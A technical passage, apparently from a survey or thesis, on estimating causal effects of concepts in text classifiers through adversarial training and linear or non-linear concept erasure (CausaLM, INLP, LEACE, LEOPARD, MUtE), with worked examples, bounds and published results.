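The encoder that keeps only the diagnosis now minimises both parts. It leaves no uncertainty about the diagnosis, and the adversary's loss is 0.325, the highest value possible once the diagnosis is known. This holds for every positive $\lambda$, so making the adversary stronger no longer favours an encoder that discards the diagnosis.

The conditional adversary can also recover style from the encoder with the unreliable mark. For a depressed patient, that mark is wrong only if the note is wordy. An adversary given both the true label "depressed" and the mark "not depressed" can therefore predict with certainty that the note is wordy. Its average loss falls to 0.270, and the encoder loses the advantage it had against an ordinary adversary.

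The best evidence for conditioning comes from Veitch and colleagues, who penalised a predictor when the distribution of its outputs differed between values of the concept. One version of the penalty compared all texts, and another compared only texts with the same label. In tests on product reviews and MultiNLI, the version that conditioned on the label worked better where the causal structure called for it. Veitch and colleagues mention adversaries as another way to enforce the same condition. Neither Feder and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues tried a conditional adversary, so its benefit for CausaLM's estimates remains a theoretical prediction.

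In CausaLM, the extra input could include the emotion label as well as the control concepts. The label is already available because the method takes the classifier's training data as input. The adversary for gender would then no longer penalise the encoder for information about joy. Fresh probes need the same change, so the analyst would train one probe on the control labels alone and another on the labels and the vector, and count only the difference in their accuracy as leakage.

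Conditioning does not help with confounders that have no label, and it can still remove too much. Suppose one hospital trains its doctors to write long notes and also admits patients with worse insomnia. Even among patients with depression, long notes will then mention insomnia more often. A conditional adversary for style will push the encoder to forget insomnia, although rewriting a note in a plain style would not change how the patient sleeps. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that when the concept and the rest of the text have a common cause, an invariant predictor need not satisfy their independence conditions, so enforcing those conditions discards information that the predictor could legitimately use.

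### Training on pairs of texts

Pairs of texts that differ only in the treated concept avoid the problem, because the analyst can train the encoder directly, without a probe, to give both texts the same vector. Kumar and colleagues recommend this alternative and note that training on good pairs does not push the encoder to drop features of the main task. How well this works depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every way a text can express the concept. For example, an encoder trained on pairs that swap "he" and "she" could still respond to gendered names.

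A limited set of such pairs may be enough for reducing bias, since the trained encoder can then process any number of new texts. The case for training a counterfactual encoder is weaker when the goal is to measure an effect, because an analyst who has the pairs can run the original classifier on both versions of each text and compare the outputs.

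## What leftover and over-removed information does to the estimate

If an encoder keeps part of the treated concept, the estimate usually comes out too small. If it loses part of another concept, the estimate can come out too large. The two errors can also cancel, so a nearly correct estimate may come from an encoder that failed in both ways. A model with two features can show how these errors arise.

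### Two features and two errors

Suppose a classifier reads clinical notes and scores each patient's risk of returning to hospital. Let $t$ be the doctor's style, with +1 for a wordy note and −1 for a plain one. Let $m$ be the diagnosis, with +1 for depression and −1 for anything else. The score is

$$s = \alpha t + \beta m$$

and a final step turns it into a probability. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the diagnosis counts twice as much as the style. Removing the style perfectly would set $t$ to 0 and change every score by 1, so the correct estimate is 1.

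Now suppose the counterfactual encoder keeps a share $\rho$ of the style and loses a share $\delta$ of the diagnosis. If the classifier's weights stay the same, the change in the score is

$$s - s' = (1-\rho)\,\alpha t + \delta\beta m$$

If the encoder keeps 30 per cent of the style and all of the diagnosis, every score changes by 0.7, and the estimate is 30 per cent too low. If the encoder also loses 15 per cent of the diagnosis, the change is $0.7t + 0.3m$. Its size is 1.0 in notes where style and diagnosis agree and 0.4 in notes where they differ. They agreed in 90 per cent of the 1,000 notes in the earlier example, so the average is 0.94. The estimate is then only 6 per cent too low, even though the encoder keeps as much of the style as before and has lost some of the diagnosis.

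The table shows how the average size of the change varies with the encoder and with how often style and diagnosis agree. The correct value is always 1.

| Style kept | Diagnosis lost | Agree in 10% of notes | Agree in 50% | Agree in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

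The encoder in the last row has forgotten nothing about the style, but its estimate is exactly right because losing half of the diagnosis happens to change the score by 1. A match with the ground truth is therefore weak evidence that the encoder worked as intended, unless the match holds across many effects of different sizes.

Over-removal can also create an effect where there is none. If the classifier does not use style, so that $\alpha = 0$, losing 15 per cent of the diagnosis gives an estimate of 0.3. Kumar and colleagues produced such false effects by applying INLP, which removes a concept by repeated projection, to their clean classifiers, for which removing the concept should have changed nothing. Where the concept and the task label were correlated in the data used for removal, accuracy eventually fell to random guessing on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and to below 60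 per cent on two sets of tweets. An analyst who took a drop in accuracy as proof that a classifier used the concept would have been wrong about all of these classifiers.

An analyst can partly separate the two errors by comparing texts that follow the usual correlation with texts that break it. In the example, the changes are 1.0 and 0.4. Half of their sum, 0.7, is due to style, and half of their difference, 0.3, is due to the lost diagnosis. This works only if style has the same effect on the score in both groups. The comparison should use scores rather than probabilities, because a fall of 1 in the score lowers the probability by 0.07 from 3 to 2 but by 0.24 from 0.5 to −0.5. An analyst can't tell from the comparison whether 0.7 is an effect of 1 with 30 per cent leakage or an effect of 0.7 with no leakage.

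### How retraining amplifies a faint trace

CausaLM trains a new classifier on the counterfactual encoder instead of keeping the old classifier's weights, which makes leakage much more harmful. If the vector contains $0.3t$ instead of $t$, the new classifier can give it a weight of 3.33 instead of 1 and reproduce the old scores exactly. The estimate is then zero, although the encoder removed 70 per cent of the feature. If only 1 per cent remained, the weight would have to be 100.

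Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits this. Suppose style and diagnosis are unrelated and the new classifier fits the old scores by least squares, with a penalty of $\kappa w^2$ on the weight $w$ for the trace. The best weight and the share of the effect that it restores are

$$w = \frac{\alpha\rho}{\rho^2+\kappa}, \qquad \frac{w\rho}{\alpha} = \frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2+\kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 0.01$ and a true effect of 1, the estimates are as follows.

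| Style kept | Estimate with the old weights | Estimate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Half of the effect comes back when the trace is as large as $\sqrt{\kappa}$, here 10 per cent. Below that, the penalty quickly makes the trace useless. Random noise around the trace acts like a larger penalty, since its variance adds to $\kappa$ in both formulas, but the classifier also amplifies the noise along with the trace. TReATE averages absolute differences, so it includes the amplified noise in the effect, as it does the noise from retraining.

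Retraining also repairs over-removal if the encoder has only scaled the diagnosis down, so after retraining, over-removal matters mainly when the encoder has destroyed information. Suppose the encoder keeps 30 per cent of the style and loses 15 per cent of the diagnosis, and the two agree in 90 per cent of the notes. With the same penalty on both weights, the new classifier's score is $0.81t + 2.12m$, close to the original $t + 2m$. Retraining lowers the estimate from 0.94 to 0.09. The weight on the diagnosis rises above 2 because the classifier partly uses the diagnosis to make up for the missing style.

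Adversarial training can leave a concept detectable after a small change of scale. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) re-examined two adversarial methods on a standard data set about adults' incomes. One of them trains the encoder to make the adversary's probabilities equal, the remedy for circling described earlier. A new classifier with the adversary's design could not predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's vectors at all. The same kind of classifier could predict it after standard scaling, which subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. Building a similar scaling step into the adversary made little difference. The paper concludes that such training may only "obfuscate" the information so that the adversary cannot detect it.

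The encoders in those tests were small networks for tabular data, so the result may not carry over to BERT. But if a CausaLM user standardises the vectors before training the emotion classifier, which is common and seems harmless, this could bring back part of the effect.

### From probe accuracy to the size of the missing effect

Multiplying a feature by 0.3 makes it fainter but no less informative. To bound the effect that a retrained classifier could restore, we need a measure that doesn't depend on scale. Total variation distance is one. If $P$ is the distribution of the encoder's vectors for sentences about women and $Q$ the distribution for sentences about men, then

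$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

where $A$ is any set of vectors. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

A probe amounts to a choice of $A$, since it answers "woman" for some vectors and "man" for the rest. It is right for a share $P(A)$ of the women and $1-Q(A)$ of the men. The average of these two shares, its balanced accuracy, is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + P(A) - Q(A))$. The best possible probe therefore has a balanced accuracy of

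$$a^* = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, proved the equivalent statement about the lowest possible error.

The same distance limits how differently any classifier on the encoder can treat the two groups. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves this by turning the classifier into a probe. Suppose an emotion classifier answers "joy" for 62 per cent of the sentences about women and 50 per cent of those about men. A probe that guesses "woman" whenever the classifier answers "joy" is right for 62 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men, so its balanced accuracy is 56 per cent. If no probe can do better than 56 per cent, no classifier can have a gap above 0.12. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses a more general result, that processing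 the vectors can never increase the distance between the groups. For the average probability $p_k$ of any label, it follows that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[p_k \mid \text{women}] - \mathbb{E}[p_k \mid \text{men}]\big| \le \mathrm{TV} = 2a^* - 1$$

CausaLM adds up the changes over all the labels, which doubles the limit.

| Best balanced accuracy | Largest gap for one label | Largest gap summed over labels |
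|---|---|---|
| 50.35% | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 56% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

On this scale, the 56 per cent that Elazar and Goldberg measured with a fresh probe would allow a gap larger than any of the three gender effects in CausaLM's experiments, which ranged from 0.086 to 0.210. Even 52 per cent, slightly above chance, would allow a gap of 0.08. A classifier on the counterfactual encoder could then keep nearly all of the gender effect that Feder and colleagues measured in balanced data, and comparing the two encoders would not reveal it.

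Ruling out small effects requires precise probing. The smallest effect in those experiments was 0.014, for race in balanced data. To exclude a leftover gap of that size, an analyst would have to show the best accuracy is below 50.35 per cent. With about 6,750 test sentences, the margin of error for a probe's accuracy is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.35 points would take about 78,000 sentences.

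The limit applies only to the difference between group averages. If names are random, that difference is the average signed effect of gender. But the ground-truth effect also includes responses to gender that cancel out across sentences in that average.

When concepts are correlated, the limit is of little use unless the analyst calculates it separately for each value of the control. For example, if an encoder keeps only the diagnosis, a probe can still guess the style with 90 per cent accuracy. The limit on the gap is then 0.8, even though rewriting a note in another style would change nothing.

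The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, $a^*$. A trained probe shows only that $a^*$ is at least as high as the probe's own accuracy, so it gives a lower bound on the distance between the groups. A probe at 56 per cent proves that a gap of 0.12 is possible, since the probe itself has one. A probe at 50 per cent doesn't prove that the gap is zero, because *Controllable Guarantees* reports a probe that found nothing until its input was rescaled.

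Proving that little information remains requires an upper bound on the accuracy any adversary could reach. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses encoders whose steps can all be reversed, so the bound can be calculated from how likely each vector is in each group. In tests, the bound was close to the accuracy of trained adversaries, but it depends on estimated distributions of the original data and can't be calculated this way for BERT.

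*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) instead trains an adversary to be as close to optimal as possible and runs a statistical test on its predictions. The test accounts for the uncertainty from a limited sample, but the guarantee still depends on how good the adversary is.

### CausaLM's errors in the light of the model

TReATE was too high for the five smallest effects that Feder and colleagues measured and too low for the four largest. Leakage and over-removal together would produce this pattern. Suppose the second classifier retains 5 per cent of the treated concept's effect, and losing information about unrelated features shifts the outputs by 0.04. In the two-feature model with unrelated features, the average change is the larger of that shift and the other 95 per cent of the effect. A true effect of 0.014 then gives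 an estimate of 0.04, and a true effect of 0.397 gives 0.38. The published estimates for effects of those sizes were 0.046 and 0.385.

This is conjecture. The two published figures come from different concepts and different encoders, and two freely chosen numbers can fit almost any pair of results. Retraining noise also affects the errors, as does, for gender and race, the difference between swapping and removing a concept.

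Cancelling errors are most plausible for race in the aggressive version. Removing only race information should have given an estimate of at most half the measured effect, but the estimate nearly equalled the full effect. Race and emotion were correlated in those sentences, as style and diagnosis are in the notes, so losing some information about emotion would have shifted most predictions in the same direction as removing race. The emotion classifier on this encoder was still 97 per cent accurate on balanced data, which is evidence against a large loss, but a classifier can become less confident without making more mistakes. If the errors did cancel, predictions should change more in sentences that follow the correlation than in those that break it.

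The same experiment is evidence against the worst case of amplification, in which the new classifier restores most of the effect of race from a faint trace. In that case, the estimate could hardly have been as high as 0.332 without a large error from another source. The new classifier would also have kept making the mistakes that come from using race as a shortcut, but it made far fewer errors than the original. The published results don't rule out substantial amplification for the smaller effects.

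### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues measured leakage and over-removal separately for six methods that edit a model's vectors. They call an edit complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. In the two-feature model, completeness falls as $\rho$ rises, and selectivity falls as $\delta$ rises.

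Canby and colleagues' test uses Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", in which BERT has to fill the gap with "lock" or "locks". The target property is the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the property to protect is the number of the other noun, "keys". They trained two validation probes to read these properties from BERT's vectors, using data in which the two were unrelated so that neither probe would rely on the other property. They then edited the vectors and looked at how the probes' outputs changed.

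If an edit removes a property with two values, the probe should give each a probability of 0.5. With $\hat P$ for the probe's actual output and $U$ for this even split, the completeness of a removal is

$$C = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P, U)$$

For an edit that swaps singular and plural, the ideal probe output is certainty about the new value, and completeness $C$ is one minus the distance between the actual output and that ideal. Selectivity $S$ is one minus the change in the probe's output for the protected property, scaled so that the largest possible change gives $S = 0$. Reliability combines the two as their harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either is low. An edit that changes nothing would therefore have perfect selectivity but a reliability close to zero.

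The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the vector until a non-linear probe predicts the other number. AlterRep pushes the vector to the other side of the boundaries of INLP's linear classifiers, and RLACE is another linear removal method.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
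|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was both complete and highly selective, and stronger settings generally made removal more complete but less selective. Removal was the least reliable type of edit in this layer and in nearly all the others. After INLP, the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers an average probability of about 0.83, far from an even split.

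Incomplete edits also changed BERT's predictions less. Before editing, BERT predicted the correct verb form 98.6 per cent of the time, and AlterRep reversed nearly all of its predictions in most settings. An analyst who used a less complete method to measure how much BERT depends on grammatical number would have found a smaller effect.

Canby and colleagues suspect that removal itself is the problem. Changing "boy" to "boys" produces an ordinary sentence, but removing number produces a vector that corresponds to no possible text, because every English noun is either singular or plural. The validation probes had not been trained on such vectors, and their response to this unfamiliar input may explain part of the low completeness. Removing gender raises a similar problem for CausaLM.

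The scores can't be applied directly to CausaLM, because Canby and colleagues edited the vectors of a model with fixed weights and did not test adversarial fine-tuning. They argue that fixed weights are appropriate because the goal is to find out whether an existing model already uses a property, not whether it could be trained to. CausaLM is meant to answer the same question about the original classifier, but it involves training a new one. A validation probe trained on unedited vectors might miss a trace that has shrunk to a tenth of its normal size, whereas the new classifier could amplify it. Completeness for CausaLM therefore has to be measured with probes trained on the counterfactual encoder's own vectors.

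Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to newer language models, including Llama-3-8B. Their method makes the edit without a probe. To turn a singular subject into a plural one, it shifts the model's internal vector in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". This gave higher reliability than earlier methods on two sets of grammatical tests. The method is less useful for measuring an effect, though, because it chooses the edit for its influence on the output. The size of the resulting change is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the property would have influenced the output by itself.

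### Checking an estimate without counterfactual texts

Most of CausaLM's intended users have no ground truth to compare with, but they can still look for each kind of error before they trust an estimate, starting with leakage. To check for it, they can train several fresh probes on the counterfactual encoder, including linear ones, networks with one and two hidden layers, and random forests. The variety matters because in *Controllable Guarantees*, some encoders looked fair with a logistic regression but not with a random forest or a larger network. The probes should receive the same vectors as the final classifier, both with and without standard scaling. Users then pick the best probe on one set of texts, measure its balanced accuracy $a$ on another, and convert that into a gap of $2(2a-1)$. If the estimate is 0.12 and the best probe already allows a leftover gap of 0.10, the true effect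 could be almost twice the estimate. If the treated and control concepts are correlated, the probes also need the control labels as an input.

The analyst should also probe for the concepts that the encoder should have kept. CausaLM's control heads cover only the concepts they were trained on, so the probes should include any other labeled concept, and above all the label of the main task. To balance forgetting against retention, *MANCE* (2026) limits how much accuracy a control concept may lose and then, for each removal method, picks the training step with the least leakage within that limit. CausaLM users could choose $\lambda$, the weight of forgetting, in the same way. They could also plot the estimate against $\lambda$. An estimate that levels off once the probes reach chance is more credible than one that keeps rising while control accuracy falls.

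Another test for over-removal is to restore the treated concept, a control that Elazar and colleagues introduced for amnesic probing. In CausaLM, the analyst would add the true gender label to each vector from the counterfactual encoder and train the emotion classifier again. If the encoder has lost only gender, the new predictions should be close to those of the original classifier. Any remaining difference comes from other lost information or from retraining.

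The third check is the placebo encoder, which needs more than one run. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed random directions from a model's vectors and found that the effect on accuracy varied widely, so a single draw could lead to a false conclusion. In two of the three experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions harmed the main task more than removing the target property with INLP did. For CausaLM, several placebo encoders with different random seeds would show how large an estimate can get without any removal. The real encoder also needs several seeds, and its estimates should lie clearly above the placebo's.

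The next check is Kumar and colleagues' test with a classifier that doesn't use the concept. Their clean classifiers may not be suitable here, because a pre-trained encoder may respond to gender even without a correlation in the training data. A concept that a program can insert and remove is safer. For example, the analyst could begin each sentence about Sara or Dan with "On Tuesday" or "On Thursday" at random, train the emotion classifier, and then switch the days to confirm that they have almost no effect. The test is harder and more informative if the days are correlated with emotion in the texts used for adversarial fine-tuning but random in those used to train the classifiers. The fine-tuning may then remove information about emotion, although the true effect of the day is still close to zero. An estimate well above the placebo level would reveal over-removal.

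The last check uses the same days to plant an effect of known size. Suppose a quarter of the sentences are joyful, and the analyst relabels as joyful 10 per cent of the other sentences that begin with "On Tuesday". A well-trained classifier will learn to raise the probability of joy by about 0.10 in those sentences. The planted effect of switching the day is then about 0.15 on CausaLM's scale, and running the original classifier on both versions of each sentence gives the exact figure. Because each day appears in half of the sentences, an encoder that has forgotten only the day should lead to an estimate of about half that, 0.075. Repeating the check with effects ranging from zero to well above the estimate for the real concept shows how large an effect must be for the method to detect it, and whether the method's errors grow or shrink as the effect gets larger.

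*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) tests whether features that a network has suppressed can be recovered, using a model in which every feature's contribution is known exactly. However, an artificial feature is usually easier to remove than a real one. For example, two fixed phrases give an adversary far less to find than a doctor's style, which runs through a whole note. The planted concept should therefore take many forms, some of them rare, and be about as correlated with the control concepts as the real one is. If the method gets the planted effect wrong, its estimate for the real concept is not usable. If it gets the planted effect right, the remaining doubt is whether the real concept is harder to remove.

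## Erasing a concept without an adversary

An analyst can also remove the concept from the vectors an encoder has already produced, without changing the encoder. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and LEACE both do this by calculating a matrix from a sample of vectors and concept labels, then applying it to the vector of any text. Because neither method requires fine-tuning a second encoder, they avoid the noise that another round of fine-tuning would add, and the original classifier head can take the edited vectors as input. They are also more reliable than an adversary at hiding the concept from linear classifiers. But they handle correlated concepts no better, and for effect estimation this is a more serious problem than failing to hide the concept fully.

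### Projecting until linear classifiers fail

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP. It starts with a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the encoder's vectors. For a concept with two values, the classifier's weights form one vector $w$, and its answer depends on the text only through $w\cdot h$. The next step removes that direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

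Now $w\cdot h$ is zero for every text, so the classifier gives the same answer for Sara as for Dan. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors can usually still predict gender using another direction, so the analyst removes that direction too and repeats this until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the more common value. Each round removes one dimension, and the rounds combine into a single projection matrix.

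Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, each representing a single word with a male or female association. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent. Removing ten directions learned from data reduced accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten chosen by people, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7 per cent. A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy after the 35 rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues state that INLP gives no protection against non-linear classifiers.

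The projection also removes information that later tasks need. On tweets with race and sentiment correlated as strongly as in Elazar and Goldberg's unbalanced data, INLP lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier from 84 to 67 per cent. Some loss was inevitable, since race had helped predict sentiment. But the original classifier reached 76 per cent even when race didn't help, so INLP must have removed information about sentiment as well.

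This is a likely reason for INLP's large overestimates in CausaLM's comparison, where its figure for race in balanced data was 42 times the measured effect. Feder and colleagues blame missing controls, but their use of INLP's default settings may also have contributed. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less. Most of INLP's effects appeared only after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. Later rounds remove directions that hardly predict the concept, so most of what they remove is other information. According to *Shielded Representations* (2023), each projection also shortens the vectors, which shrink to zero if the rounds continue.

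When concepts are correlated, INLP can erase the control concept even if it is not run for too many rounds. In the clinical notes example, style $t$ and diagnosis $m$ are each +1 or −1 and agree in 90 per cent of the notes. If the vector contains only these two numbers and the first classifier uses $t$, the first round removes $t$. But $m$ still predicts the style correctly 90 per cent of the time, so the second round removes $m$ and leaves nothing. For a classifier with the score $t + 2m$, removing both changes the score by 2.8 on average, whereas removing the style alone would change every score by 1.

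### Removing the covariance in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear classifiers fail. For a concept $C$ with two values, the condition is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, C) = 0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=1] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid C=0]$$

Every number in the vector must have zero covariance with the concept, which means that the average vector is the same for both groups. The proof uses the fact that the usual losses for training classifiers, including logistic loss, are convex, so variation in a classifier's scores around each group's average can't lower the expected loss. A linear classifier therefore can't do better on the real vectors than it would if each woman had the average woman's vector and each man the average man's. If the two averages are the same, it can't do better than a constant guess.

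Many edits satisfy the condition, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix and a constant:

$$\tilde h = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

Read from the right, the formula first subtracts the average vector and then applies $W$, which rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. $P$ keeps only the part of the result that is correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts that part from the original vector. For gender, this removes only one dimension, even if many directions are correlated with gender.

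Belrose and colleagues used both INLP and LEACE to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors. INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left the parts of speech partly readable, whereas LEACE removed only 17. The researchers edited one layer at a time and measured how much worse BERT became at filling in hidden words. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so an analyst would have drawn different conclusions from the two methods about where BERT uses parts of speech.

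### Equal averages remove the confounder's influence too

The condition that makes LEACE work also limits its use for measuring effects. Let $s$ be any linear score that a classifier calculates from the original vectors, and $s'$ any linear score calculated from the edited ones. After the edit both groups have the same average vector, so they have the same average $s'$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[s-s' \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[s-s' \mid C=0] = \mathbb{E}[s \mid C=1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid C=0]$$

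The right-hand side is CONEXP, the comparison of group averages, applied to scores instead of probabilities. The edit has to remove the whole gap between the groups, whether the concept or a confounder caused it.

In the clinical example, LEACE sets the style to zero and replaces the diagnosis $m$ with $m - 0.8t$, the part of the diagnosis that style can't linearly predict. The score $t + 2m$ becomes $2m - 1.6t$, so each score changes by 2.6 instead of the correct 1. If the classifier's score were $2m$, which doesn't depend on style, LEACE would still give an effect of 1.6. The edited vector also still depends on style. For a depressed patient, its diagnosis entry is 0.2 if the note is wordy and 1.8 if it is plain.

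Retraining the head doesn't solve this, because the equation holds for any linear $s'$. Retraining can also bring back some of the bias that the edit removed. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the average gap in how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent and the gap returned to 0.158. The edit makes the average vectors for women and men equal across all the biographies, but the vectors can still differ by gender within a profession, and a refitted classifier can use those differences.

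As with an adversary, the remedy is to compare only texts with the same value of the control concept. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of this in their classification experiments. In each round they trained the gender classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession, so that it could not use profession as a clue. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE's condition, which applies to the whole data set, with one that applies separately within each class of the task. Among depressed patients, only style distinguishes a wordy note from a plain one, so an edit that deletes $t$ and keeps $m$ meets the within-class condition. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label, but it still gives the two groups equal averages, so the equation above also applies to it.

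### Why later layers can undo a linear edit

Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose one number in the vector is 0 for every man, 2 for two thirds of the women and −4 for the rest. The average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE removes nothing, and a logistic regression can't learn to predict gender from this number. But the next layer of an encoder can calculate the number's absolute value with only two standard hidden units. The result is 0 for men and at least 2 for women, so a linear classifier can then separate the two groups perfectly.

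Erasing a concept in the middle of an encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays erased in later layers. Belrose and colleagues instead edit every layer in turn, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer's vectors, pass the edited vectors on, fit it again to the second layer's output, and so on. This removes linearly readable information about the concept from each layer's output, but the calculations within a layer can still use non-linear traces.

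Even after an edit to the final vector, average predicted probabilities can still differ between groups, because softmax is not linear. If the number in the example were a classifier's score for joy, the average probability of joy would be 0.59 for women and 0.50 for men, even though their average scores are equal. The guarantee also covers only the loss, not every decision rule. A rule that guesses "woman" whenever the number is above 1 is right for two thirds of the women and all of the men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about the ranking measure AUC.

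### Erasing against any classifier

To hide a concept from non-linear classifiers as well, an edit has to give both groups the same distribution of vectors, not only the same average. Saillenfest and Lemberger pursue this with LEOPARD, their density-matching method of July 2025. If $u$ and $u'$ are the edited vectors of two randomly chosen women, and $v$ and $v'$ those of two men, LEOPARD minimises

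$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

where $k$ is a measure of similarity that falls with distance. The sum is zero only if a woman's vector is as similar to a man's, on average, as vectors within each group are to one another, and with the kernel they use this happens only when the two distributions are identical. The edit is a projection, and the analyst chooses how many dimensions to keep.

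Saillenfest and Lemberger measure leftover information by training neural probes on the edited vectors, and lost utility by training a classifier for another task. The table gives the accuracies of the probes and the classifier, in per cent, for BERT's vectors of biographies. FaRM and KRaM are older methods that train a neural network to erase the concept.

| Vectors | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
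| Original | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Always guessing the most common value | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Some of the loss in the last column is unavoidable in such unbalanced data, but even that part is a serious problem for an effect estimate, because every prediction that changes when information about the profession is missing would count as an effect of gender.

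They also report description length, which measures how hard it is for a probe to learn the concept. By that measure, FaRM erased gender more thoroughly than LEOPARD, although a probe predicted gender more accurately from FaRM's vectors. When there is no later task to test on, they count how many of a vector's nearest neighbours stay the same after the edit. None of these measures shows whether Sara's sentence and Dan's have the same edited vector.

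Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much information an edit can keep if it removes the concept completely. Their answer is

$$I(\tilde h; C) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(\tilde h; h) \le H(h \mid C)$$

where $I$ is the information that one variable carries about another and $H(h \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the concept is known. The result assumes a finite number of possible vectors, each belonging to only one group. An edit can reach the limit if the groups have the same set of probabilities, so that each vector in one group has a partner in the other that is equally common. The edit then gives both partners the same new vector. When the probabilities differ, complete erasure is still possible, but Chowdhury and colleagues' construction loses additional information.

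On artificial data, they found that INLP and LEACE kept much of the original information but leaked the concept, while FaRM and KRaM hid the concept but lost most of the other information. Their method came close to the limit. On real text embeddings, their method leaked less than the others and kept about as much information as the non-linear ones, as measured by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct the original vectors.

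The limit doesn't determine which vectors to pair, but the estimated effect depends on the pairing. Suppose four equally likely sentences say that Sara or Dan is excited or sad. One edit pairs each Sara sentence with the Dan sentence that has the same emotion, and another pairs it with the one that has the opposite emotion. Both remove gender completely and keep one bit of information about the original sentence, which is the maximum. But only the first keeps the emotion readable. After the second, an emotion classifier could only guess, and the estimated effect of gender would be huge.

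### An eraser with a counterfactual map

MUtE, which Saillenfest published in September 2026, makes the choice of partners explicit. It has one reversible function for each value of the concept, $f_w$ for women and $f_m$ for men, and both functions produce vectors with the same distribution. Applying $f_w$ to the vector of a sentence about Sara erases her gender. Reversing the other function then gives a vector for the corresponding man:

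$$h_{w \to m} = f_m^{-1}\big(f_w(h)\big)$$

A vector and its counterfactual have the same erased vector by construction. To choose among the many possible pairings, Saillenfest assumes that changing a concept shifts all vectors by roughly the same amount in the same direction. The functions first align the medians of the two groups, then adjust the finer details of the distributions over several steps.

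In tests on four data sets, neural probes trained to recover the concept from vectors erased by MUtE did little better than always guessing the most common value. On the biographies, a profession classifier was 70.2 per cent accurate after erasure with MUtE, well above its accuracy with FaRM or KRaM. On tweets, MUtE preserved sentiment slightly less well than both. MUtE relies on a classifier to predict the concept for each text, and a wrong prediction moves the vector in the wrong direction.

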